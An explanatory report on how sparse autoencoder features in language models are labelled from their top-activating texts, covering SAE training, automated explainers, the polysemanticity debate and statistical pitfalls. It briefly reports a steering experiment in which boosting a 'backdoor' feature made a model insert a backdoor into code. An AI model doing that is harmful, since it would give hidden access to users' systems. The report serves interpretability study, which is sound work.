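# Labelling sparse autoencoder features from their top-activating documents

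## What a feature is and how its top documents are used to label it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into many simpler parts, called features. Each feature has a strength, usually zero, on every piece of text the model processes. The standard way to find out what makes a feature's strength rise is to collect the texts on which it is strongest, read them, and write a short phrase, called the feature's label, that describes what they have in common.

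Researchers soon use a feature's label as its name. A researcher who reports that a model has a feature for legal language, or who searches a model for features connected with deception, relies on a phrase that a person or another language model wrote after reading a handful of texts. Labelling is often easy because the texts are all court judgments or all recipes. But sometimes the texts that activate a feature most strongly come from medicine, fluid dynamics and nutrition, with no obvious common subject. How to interpret such a list depends on how the feature arose and how the researcher compiled the list.

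### From text to features

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which depends on the token and the text before it. The vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, one of the small open models examined in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

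Interpreting a network one unit at a time works badly because a unit can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a unit with several distinct meanings polysemantic and a unit with one meaning monosemantic. A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by letting the concepts' directions overlap. The SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

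It has two halves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write the first half, the encoder, as

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the activation vector for one token. W_enc is a grid of learned numbers with one row per feature, and multiplying it by x gives one number per feature that measures how well x matches that feature's row. The term b_enc adds a learned offset to each of these numbers, and a negative offset works as a threshold. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, lists each feature's activation on that token. A feature fires when its activation is above zero.

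The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from f:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation, adds up the results, and adds a vector b_dec that is the same for every token. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction. f is far longer than x, but almost all of its entries are zero. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% active on any one input.

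Training adjusts the learned numbers to make a loss as small as possible. In the same notation, the loss that Cunningham and colleagues used is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, multiplied by α, a number the researcher chooses in advance. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the second term, an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything meaningful. If α is too high, the SAE loses information.

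As an invented example of this tradeoff, let x be (3, 1) and b_dec be (1, 0.5), and suppose one feature fires with activation 2 in the direction (1, 0). The reconstruction is (3, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.25. A second feature with direction (0, 1) could remove that error by firing at 0.5. This would lower the loss by 0.2 if α is 0.1, because the penalty would rise by only 0.05, but it would raise the loss by 0.75 if α is 2, because the penalty would rise by 1.

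Neither term in the loss measures meaning. A set of directions lowers the loss if it reconstructs the vectors accurately and sparsely, whether or not a person could name the directions. Many features do turn out to be nameable, which is a striking empirical finding, but training does not guarantee this for any particular feature. The features also don't capture everything in the vectors. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activation vectors in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. They also found that reconstruction accuracy fell smoothly as they raised α, with no sharp change to suggest a natural value, and took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the vectors.

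### From features to a ranked list

Running an SAE over a corpus yields one activation per feature per token. To rank whole documents, a researcher has to boil each document's many numbers down to one, and a common rule is to keep the largest:

score of a document = the maximum of the feature's activation over the document's tokens

The table below applies the rule to four very short documents and one feature. All the numbers are invented.

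| Document | Activation on each token | Maximum | Mean | Rank by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 0, yeast 7.2, cost 0, little 0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| B | Knead 4.1, the 2.0, dough 5.3, gently 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 |
| C | They 0, ate 0.4, warm 1.2, bread 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3 |
| D | Rain 0, delayed 0, the 0, match 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who reads the top two documents will probably label the feature "baking". Document A ranks first, although it is about a price, because one of its tokens has a very high activation and the rule ignores the other three. Ranking by mean activation would put B first. A high rank therefore means that something in the document activates the feature strongly, but the document as a whole may be about something else, which matters when the subjects of the top documents seem to clash.

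Papers differ in how precisely they state the rule. Cunningham and colleagues mention only the fragments with the top activation scores. Shu and colleagues call the procedure MaxAct and give a formula for choosing, from a large corpus, the K texts whose internal representation has the highest total match with the feature's direction. Their formula multiplies the model's representation by the decoder direction, so it bypasses the encoder, including its offset and ReLU. The two versions should usually give the same top texts, but this isn't guaranteed.

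The "documents" are usually fragments of longer texts. Cunningham and colleagues cut a 64-token fragment from each line of their corpus. Using a fixed length prevents long texts from ranking higher just because they have more tokens on which the feature could activate strongly, but someone reading the top documents may see only three sentences from the middle of an article.

A feature's top documents also depend on the corpus. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in a model whose training data was only 0.13% Arabic script. Ranking an English-only corpus by that feature would still produce top documents, but they would contain some other kind of text. Some features have no top documents at all. In the SAE that they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 features fired on none of 100 million examples.

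### When a whole document has one vector

An SAE can also split a vector that represents a whole text rather than a single token. Embedding models produce such vectors, mostly for use in search engines. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on embeddings of abstracts from about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. Instead of using the penalty on activations, their SAEs keep only the k largest activations for each abstract and set the rest to zero, with k between 16 and 128.

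Ranking is simpler here because each abstract has exactly one activation per feature, so there is no maximum to take over tokens. But that single activation doesn't show which words produced it. With a token-level SAE, a researcher can see which words in the pipe-flow paper have high activations. With one vector per abstract, the researcher has only the full two hundred words, and any property of the whole text could be what activates the feature.

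One of their astrophysics features is labelled "Critique or refutation of theories". Its top abstract, with an activation of 0.29, considers what would follow if string theory had no de Sitter vacua (roughly, no solutions describing a universe like ours). The second (0.21) reports no evidence of mass segregation in massive young star clusters, and the third (0.20) rules out a kind of primordial black hole as dark matter. The label fits all three titles and describes what the papers do with their subjects, which have little in common beyond astronomy. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether the feature depends on the argument or on a few negative words that such abstracts tend to contain.

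### Writing the label

To label a feature by hand, a person reads the texts that activate it, looks for a pattern, and writes it down. Kim and colleagues give two examples. If the activating tokens are "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label is mathematics. If they are "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label is typos, and looking for a subject that connects the words would be a mistake.

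Careful researchers test their first guess at a label. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest tokens are nearly all apostrophes, which suggests the label "apostrophes". But the feature does not fire on every apostrophe. Two other features in the same SAE cover apostrophes, one in forms such as "I'll" and "they'll" and the other in forms such as "don't". When the team removed the first feature while the model ran, the model's prediction of the letter "s" worsened most. A better label would be something like "apostrophes before a possessive or contracted s". The team needed counterexamples and an intervention to reach it, and a list of top texts contains neither.

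Bricken and colleagues made the manual work more systematic. Adam Jermyn, a team member, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. His rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how well the activations fitted it, how well the feature's effects on the model's output fitted it, and how specific the explanation was. The team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic to someone who sees only its strongest examples.

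This does not scale to tens of thousands of features, so most labels now come from an explainer, a language model that writes the label from examples. The protocol of Cunningham and colleagues is short enough to follow from start to finish:

1. Take the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and cut a 64-token fragment from each.
2. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
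3. Keep the 20 fragments with the highest scores. Skip the feature if fewer than 20 fragments show any variation in activation.
4. Give five of the 20 to GPT-4, with the rescaled number for each token, and ask it to suggest when the feature fires.

The answer is the label. A further stage, scoring, uses another language model to check how well the label predicts activations on other fragments. The first five labels from one SAE included "parts of individual names, especially last names" and "legal terms and court case references". Another, less coherent label was for the number 5, with moderate to low activation on personal names and some nouns.

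The explainer receives only five of the 50,000 fragments, or one in ten thousand, and all five are from the top of the activation ranking. It also receives the activation for each token, so in principle it can distinguish "yeast", which matters, from "cost", which does not.

O'Neill and colleagues could not supply such numbers for individual words, so they gave their explainer, GPT-4o, contrasting examples. It receives the five abstracts that activate the feature most strongly, together with randomly chosen abstracts that do not activate it. They prompt it to list everything the top abstracts share, remove whatever also appears in the inactive ones, apply Occam's razor to the remainder, and finish with a phrase of one to eight words. The inactive abstracts help because they can rule out a label such as "astronomy" that would fit everything in the collection. But the prompt also requires concepts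 to be highly specific to the subject, which favours topics, although the explainer can still arrive at "Critique or refutation of theories", as we have seen. The researcher's request for a short phrase and hint about its kind shape every label, including labels for features that no short phrase would fit.

### History of the automated method

The method was first used on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and score explanations for neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. According to EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own labelling software, they gave the explainer a list with one token per line, followed by a tab and the activation. In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported that there were 307,200 neurons and that the vast majority of the explanations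 scored poorly, with a little over 1,000 neurons having explanations that scored at least 0.8. That autumn two teams applied the procedure to SAE features, Cunningham and colleagues in September with GPT-4 and Bricken and colleagues in October with Anthropic's Claude. Both found that features scored better than neurons. EleutherAI later estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

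### A published feature and a constructed one

Many of these labels appear on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature. Feature 5549, a fairly ordinary example, belongs to an SAE with 24,576 features that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "nutrition-related items", and GPT-4o mini, using the same prompting method, labelled it "terms associated with nutrition and health-related topics".

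The two explainers' labels sound equally reasonable, but the second is broader. A leaflet about blood-pressure tablets fits only the second label, so someone using the feature to find text about health would expect it to fire on the leaflet, while someone who had only the first label would count that firing as an error.

The rest of the page does not show which label is better. It gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as 1.283%. The corpus has 24,576 fragments of 128 tokens each, so if the density refers to that corpus, the feature fires on roughly 40,000 tokens. A label that an explainer wrote from a few strong examples has to cover all of them. The page also lists the output tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. "Yeast", at the top of the list, and "noodles" fit either label, but "bubbles", "LEDs", "hover" and "markings" fit neither. The list is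 weak evidence about what activates the feature, because it concerns the feature's effect on the model's predictions, and for a feature in the middle of a network it is only a rough guide even to that.

The labels for feature 5549 at least agree with each other. For the harder case, where labels disagree, this report returns to one invented example. A researcher ranks the documents in a mixed corpus by how strongly they activate one feature of a language model. The top three are a clinical trial comparing doses of a drug, a paper on the flow of water through pipes, and a study of people's vitamin intake. The SAE works token by token, so she could inspect the activations on individual words, but so far she has only read the three documents. She has not looked at texts lower in the ranking, or at similar texts that don't activate the feature.

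An explainer given the same three documents would almost certainly return some label. It might return "scientific research", which is true of all three but also of many texts on which the feature may never fire, or "health and medicine", which leaves out the pipes. On a feature page, either label would look the same as a correct one.

There are four ways to read the list. The documents may share a property other than their topic; for instance, all three might report how some outcome changes as a measured quantity increases. The feature may have several separate meanings, so that drug doses, flowing water and vitamins each activate it for a different reason. It may have no coherent meaning, and be a direction that helps the SAE reconstruct activation vectors but matches no concept a person could state. Or the top documents may be too skewed a sample to show which of these is true, since three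 texts from the extreme end of a ranking may not resemble the thousands that activate the feature less strongly.

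## First reading: the documents share a property that is not their topic

The drug trial, the pipe-flow paper and the vitamin study have different subjects, but all three report how an outcome changes with a measured quantity. They might also share a grammatical pattern, such as "the higher the x, the lower the y", or a tone, such as caution in reporting a weak effect. If a feature fires on any of these properties, its top documents will look random to a reader who sorts them by subject.

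Features of this general kind exist in large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports the best-known examples, from SAEs trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features.

### Features that cross languages, images and kinds of code

One of these features fires on the Golden Gate Bridge's name in English, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and on photographs of the bridge, even though the team trained the SAEs on text alone. These inputs share no string of letters, so the feature must depend on something more abstract than spelling. To check the label, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted examples at different activation strengths. It fitted nearly all the examples with strong activations, and fitted those with weak activations less well.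 The team also tried steering, which means changing a feature's strength while the model runs to see how the output changes. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model they were studying began to describe itself as the bridge.

The bridge is still a topic, so a closer match to the researcher's puzzling list is a feature that fires on backdoors in computer code, which are hidden ways into a program. The images that activate it most strongly show devices with hidden cameras or microphones, advertisements for software that secretly records typing, and jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. Someone sorting these examples by subject would get programming, electronics and jewellery, but each example involves something hidden that gives a person secret access. Steering also supported this reading, because raising the feature's activation made the model write a backdoor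 into code it was completing.

The most careful check was of a feature that fires on mistakes in code. The team first saw it fire on a misspelled variable name in Python, which fit several labels. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. Nor was it a feature for typos, since it did not fire on misspelled English prose but did fire on errors that involve no misspelling, such as division by zero. The steering results were more specific than in the other two cases. Raising the feature made the model predict an error message for code that had no bug. Pushing it below zero made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

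This sequence is a good model for anyone who suspects that a feature responds to an abstract property, because each step used an example that fit one candidate label but not another. A list of top-activating examples rarely contains such cases. More misspelled variables would not have separated "typo" from "code error", because they fit both labels.

The team picked these features out of millions because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how common such features are. They do show that a feature can have one meaning even when its top-activating documents cover unrelated subjects, and that researchers can sometimes confirm that meaning by experiment.

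### Why readers look for topics

Even if abstract features are real, a reader's first thought is to look for a shared subject, partly because researchers often use SAEs to organise collections of documents by subject. The prompt that O'Neill and colleagues gave their explainer, for example, asked for concepts specific to the field. There is also a mathematical argument that SAEs find topics by design.

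A topic model is a statistical method for finding themes in a collection of documents. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) extend this model to embeddings and show that the SAE's training objective follows from the extended model.

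A simplified version of the derivation uses the notation of the previous section. Suppose that a document's vector x is a sum of topic directions, each multiplied by a strength in the list f, plus random noise:

x = W_dec f + b_dec + noise

The most probable strengths, given x, are those that make the following sum as small as possible:

−log p(x | f) − log p(f)

The first term measures how badly the strengths explain the vector. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², this term equals ‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ², apart from a constant. The second term measures how implausible the strengths were before anyone saw the vector. If high strengths are exponentially rarer than low ones, at a rate λ, it equals λ‖f‖₁, again apart from a constant. Multiplying the sum by 2σ² gives

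‖x − x̂‖² + 2σ²λ‖f‖₁

This is the SAE loss from before, with α = 2σ²λ. Using the penalty to keep features sparse amounts to assuming that each document draws on few topics and that most topics are weak in it.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are better understood as thematic components than as directions for steering a model. On that view, it is right to look for a theme in the top documents, but the derivation doesn't require a direction to match a subject in the everyday sense. A "topic" in a topic model is a pattern that recurs across documents, usually a set of words that tend to appear together. "Dose-dependent", "increase", "threshold" and "rate" could form such a set, which would group the drug trial with the pipe-flow paper. A set containing "I", "my" and "yesterday" would pick out personal stories on any subject.

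The argument also concerns vectors for whole texts, where subject matter is likely to be prominent. The code-error feature comes from a token-level SAE inside a language model, and steering with it changed the model's behavior as its label predicts. So the topic-model view is a good reason to try subjects first, but only weak evidence that a feature is meaningless when no subject fits.

### The cat-and-car neuron

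Nick Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field has made this kind of mistake for years. The essay is about neurons, the units a network has before anyone trains an SAE on it. He is partly correcting himself, since he co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which helped establish the study of individual neurons, and in 2023 launched OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

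*Zoom In* described a neuron that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, and it became a textbook example of polysemanticity. Many researchers explained such neurons by superposition, but Cammarata now thinks this one detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

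Other images fit Cammarata's proposal. According to IBTimes UK, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires on pool tables but not on the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. The dobermann is especially useful because it distinguishes "V shape" from "animal face", much as English typos distinguished two labels for the code-error feature. These images are the strongest evidence if Cammarata chose them after settling on the V shape, since someone who has already seen the images can adjust the description to fit them.

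The V shape may not fully describe what the neuron responds to either. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, which is a more modest claim. If a cat's face activates the neuron more strongly than an equally pointed flame, then "V shape" leaves out something the neuron responds to.

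Cammarata says he had seen the same grid of images hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common, and that he then found the pattern within seconds. He now asks himself how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns such as "cats and cars" or "drugs, pipes and vitamins". He also reports finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose, whether a dog or a car is in it.

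The Hyperdimensional blog post *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, parts for racing bicycles, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. Italy manufactures or grows all of them, but this is hard to see from the list alone.

### "pr" words and recursive generalization

Cammarata's examples from language models, several of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, are closer to the problem of labelling features. One neuron responds to feeling vindicated when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, so its top texts could be about kettles, shoes or laptops. Cammarata says neurons for a feeling or a social cue are among the most common his team has found.

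Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses containing Base64 and on some Bengali text. Base64 encodes data as a string of ordinary characters that looks like gibberish to a person. Cammarata expected that this neuron would finally be an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also revealed a connection to "pr".

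Base64 uses a fixed rule to turn every three characters into four, so "press" becomes "cHJlc3M=". Any lowercase word of three or more letters that starts with "pr" will start with "cHJ" if the encoding begins at its first letter. A network that is often trained on "pr" words in both forms could learn to treat "cHJ" as another spelling of "pr". The three kinds of text share a property that someone reading only the raw strings cannot see.

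Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. He compares a neuron to a branch that sprouts smaller branches during training. In his example, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, because "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". But "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", and a word such as "Riyadh" contains "iy" but is unrelated to home repairs.

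This example supports a weaker conclusion than the V shape does. If the V-shape account is right, one property is present in every image that activates the neuron strongly. "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" only form a chain in which each item resembles the next. A label that describes the start of the chain won't fit the end, and a label that covers the whole chain will be either vague or a list. Cammarata says we should treat such a neuron as having a few grouped meanings, but someone who wants to predict when it fires still needs to know all of them.

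### How many neurons have one meaning?

Individual cases might be exceptions, so Cammarata also estimated how common they are. The figures below come from the press accounts and the essay passages that thezvi quotes.

| Model | What Cammarata examined | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | A random 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
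| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in many recent models can take positive or negative values, and the audit treats each pole as a separate unit. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative can therefore count as two clean poles. If every neuron had two poles, and each pole had a 90% chance of being clean regardless of the other, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons.

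The jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models and standards, as Mowshowitz points out. The two GPT-2 XL figures, 1.7% and 70%, concern the same network but measure different things. The 1.7% figure, from 2023, counts neurons whose explanations a language model could use to predict their activations well. It depends heavily on the pass mark. It represents about 5,200 neurons, several times the number whose explanations scored at least 0.8. The 70% figure counts neurons with one main meaning, which a neuron can have even if no short label predicts its activations accurately.

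With 500 randomly chosen neurons, sampling gives an estimate of 70% a margin of error of about four percentage points. Changing the definition of "one main meaning" could shift the estimate much more.

Cammarata acknowledges much of this. IBTimes UK reports that he calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and that a technical companion paper was still to come. HeadTopics adds that the audit's percentages depend on the thresholds and that the work has not been peer reviewed. In the essay, he suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this highly speculative. He still lists superposition as a possible cause of apparent polysemanticity, alongside bad tools, bad explanations and poor learning by the network, but claims that it explains much less than researchers thought.

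### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The audit allows a pole with one main job to have small offshoots, so "one main job" and "several meanings, one of them dominant" can describe the same neuron. Suppose 85% of a neuron's strong activations are on "pr" words and 15% are on something only loosely connected with them. Cammarata could reasonably call it a "pr" neuron with an offshoot, and Nanda could reasonably call it polysemantic, even though they agree about every activation. The label "pr" alone would still be wrong for 15% of those activations.

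Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. The newspaper's example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. A related objection is that understanding a model requires knowing how its neurons connect into circuits, as well as what each one detects. HeadTopics credits this point to Nanda, while Singularity Hub credits it to Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher. These are serious objections to the hope that labelling neurons will make AI systems safe. They matter less for whether a strange list of examples has a common property, because a neuron could have one clear meaning and still be part of a circuit that nobody understands.

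Cammarata partly anticipated the point about circuits. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he describes neurons as "control flow", meaning that a neuron matters for what it lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks. If he is right, labelling a neuron requires looking at its effects as well as at what activates it, and the effects can help to show which of several descriptions is correct. The steering experiments on the code-error feature used effects in this way.

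### From neurons to features

Cammarata's audits cover only neurons, so applying his conclusions to SAE features is an inference. It is also slightly ironic, because he argues that researchers can study a network's own parts without first untangling them.

His argument about readers carries over best from neurons to features. A reader who notices only the nouns in a ranked list of examples can miss a shared pose, feeling or spelling rule. Features may even be easier to explain than neurons, since they scored better in the early tests and their activations never go below zero, so only the positive ones need explaining.

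His account of where related meanings come from applies less well to SAE features. Recursive generalization describes how a neuron develops while the language model learns. Researchers usually train an SAE on an already trained model, and nothing in the SAE's loss rewards it for keeping all the offshoots of "iy" in one feature. An SAE with enough features might give each offshoot its own. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar in one SAE, where three features divided up the apostrophes. Therefore, if a feature's top documents come from unrelated fields, the researcher cannot assume that the feature's meanings developed from a common origin.

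Some direct evidence on how closely learned units match neurons comes from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to reproduce a layer's computation instead of rebuilding one vector. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", compares the neurons of a "teacher" with those of a "student" that learns to do the same work. Some student neurons are near copies of teacher neurons. But in a narrow student, about as many teacher neurons are represented only in superposition, spread over several student neurons, as are copied.

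The boundary between the two groups is blurry. The researchers used the student to predict the teacher's neurons and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction. At one student size, the median R² was 0.858 for neurons with a matching copy, 0.622 for those that seemed to survive without one, and 0.527 for neurons in neither group. The researchers acknowledge that their test does not discriminate strongly. At most, this suggests that conclusions about neurons will hold for some learned features and fail for others.

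### How easily a phrase fits by chance

A more basic objection to searching for hidden common properties is that a person who looks for long enough will find one in any set of texts. This applies to both neurons and features.

Suppose that a phrase is vague enough to be true of 60% of all texts. "Describes a change over time" might be one. The probability that it is true of ten randomly chosen texts is

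0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

A phrase that is true of 60% of texts has about a 0.006 chance of fitting all ten documents by coincidence, but a person looking for a connection tries many phrases. If they try 500 such phrases, the expected number that fit all ten is 500 × 0.006, or about three, even if the phrases overlap in meaning. If the phrases were independent of one another, the chance of finding at least one that fits would be about 95%.

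The researcher in our example has only three documents, which makes the problem much worse. The table shows how many of 500 phrases would fit by chance, depending on how vague the phrases are.

| Share of all texts that each phrase fits | Expected number fitting 3 random texts | Expected number fitting 10 random texts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 365 | 174 |
| 60% | 108 | 3 |
| 30% | 14 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.5 | Almost none |

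With three documents, a search through 500 phrases that are each true of only 30% of texts would still give about 14 false connections. The same can happen with a property that sounds precise, as in the Italian example. If Italy produces 60% of the kinds of goods one might list, the probability that it produces all eight items is about 1.7%, so about eight of 500 equally broad properties would fit.

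The right percentage is also higher than it first appears. All three of the researcher's documents are scientific papers, so she should ask how often a phrase is true of such papers. "Reports how one quantity varies with another" may be true of few texts on the internet but of most papers in medicine and engineering. If it is true of 80% of scientific papers, it will fit all of three randomly chosen papers about half the time.

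Nobody can count the phrases that a person or an explainer considers and rejects while reading a list, so it is hard to correct for the search afterwards. The remedy is to write the phrase down and then test it on texts that played no part in choosing it. The earlier search does not make a coincidental phrase any more likely to fit these new texts. Of the 108 phrases in the table that fit three documents by chance, we would expect fewer than one to fit ten new texts as well, and with twenty new texts the expected number falls to 0.004.

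Testing a phrase also requires texts on which the feature does not fire, because very vague phrases easily fit new activating texts. A phrase true of 90% of texts has a 35% chance of fitting all ten texts in a random sample, and a phrase true of every text will always fit. If "describes a change over time" fits all ten activating texts but also six of ten non-activating ones, it is a poor explanation of what makes the feature fire.

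The researcher can test her hunch by making predictions that could fail. If the feature fires on reports of how an outcome changes with a measured quantity, it should fire on a paper that relates crop yield to the amount of fertiliser, although none of her three documents is about farming. It should not fire on a drug trial that compares two drugs at one dose each, even though that trial resembles her top document in subject, vocabulary and style. If it fires on the drug trial but not on the crop paper, the shared property she noticed was probably a coincidence.

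## Second reading: the feature has several separate meanings

Suppose the feature does not fire on the crop paper, and the other shared properties the researcher tests fail too. The feature might then have three meanings, with drug doses, water in pipes and vitamins each activating it for a separate reason. Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons with several meanings, although Cammarata thinks it explains much less than researchers supposed. But SAEs are meant to separate concepts that superposition has mixed, so anyone who favours this reading must also explain how a mixture could survive the SAE.

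### Why a network would overlap its concepts

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to analyse completely. The input is a list c of concept strengths. Each concept is usually absent, with strength zero, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes c into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = W c

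c′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one concept's direction, and training reduces the squared difference between c and c′.

In the smallest case, the network has two concepts but only one number to store them in. It could store the first and ignore the second, or it could set h = c₁ − c₂ and recover the first concept as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first concept is present, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is present, at 0.8, then h is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8. The outputs are exactly right in both cases. But if both concepts are present at 0.8, h is 0 and both outputs are 0, so the network loses both concepts.

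If both concepts matter equally, each occurs independently with probability p, and b is zero, then ignoring the second concept gives an average loss of p/3. This is because the network misses that concept whenever it occurs, and the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Overlapping the concepts gives an average loss of p²/3, because errors arise only when both occur at once. Compared with ignoring the second concept, overlapping halves the loss if each concept appears in half of all inputs, and divides it by a hundred if each appears in one input in a hundred.

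The ReLU makes this possible by turning the unwanted −0.8 into zero. Elhage and colleagues explain that a network without a ReLU gains nothing by storing more concepts than it has dimensions. When every concept was common, their trained networks stored only the most important ones, even with the ReLU.

With five concepts in two dimensions, each occurring 5% of the time, the concepts' directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a concept at full strength also registers at cos 72°, or about 0.31, along each neighbour. If one of the network's units lay along one concept's direction, it would be polysemantic, activating strongly for that concept and weakly for its two neighbours.

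The overlapping concepts can be unrelated because the harm from overlap depends only on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this with some concepts that always occurred together and others that never did. The networks gave co-occurring concepts perpendicular directions when there was room, and tended to make mutually exclusive concepts overlap. Drug doses and pipe diameters seldom appear in the same passage, so overlapping them does little harm. The team cautions that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

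A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two perpendicular concept directions, a and b, and two units that measure (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both units respond to both concepts, although there is plenty of room. Such a mixture can even be useful. One way to multiply two quantities is

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

A unit that computes x + y rises when either quantity increases, so someone who varied them separately might report two meanings. An SAE should be able to separate the two fairly easily, because its directions need not line up with the units. Superposition is harder to undo because there are more concepts than dimensions, so no rotation can make all their directions perpendicular.

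### How an SAE can leave concepts mixed

An SAE may have too few features to give every concept its own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally states that there must be at least as many features as concepts if each concept is to have a single feature and each feature a single meaning. An SAE with fewer features must leave out some concepts or let some share a feature. Even a very large SAE may not have enough. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, point out that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but that its SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

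Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has fewer features than there are concepts, the training loss often rewards mixing concepts in one feature. They call this feature hedging. The shortage would do no harm if the SAE kept its features pure and ignored the remaining concepts. In one of their examples, an SAE has a single feature and there are two concepts, with perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂, each of length 1. Concept 1 occurs alone in 30% of texts, both occur in 10%, and concept 2 never occurs alone.

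A feature that points exactly along u₁ makes an error only when both concepts occur, and its average squared error is 0.1. Tilting it about 17° towards u₂, to 0.96u₁ + 0.29u₂, adds a small error on texts with concept 1 alone but reduces the error on texts with both, so the average falls to about 0.07. Training therefore favours the tilted direction, and Chanin and colleagues found that adding a sparsity penalty did not change which direction had the lowest loss. When they trained SAEs on similar data, the feature contained a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1.

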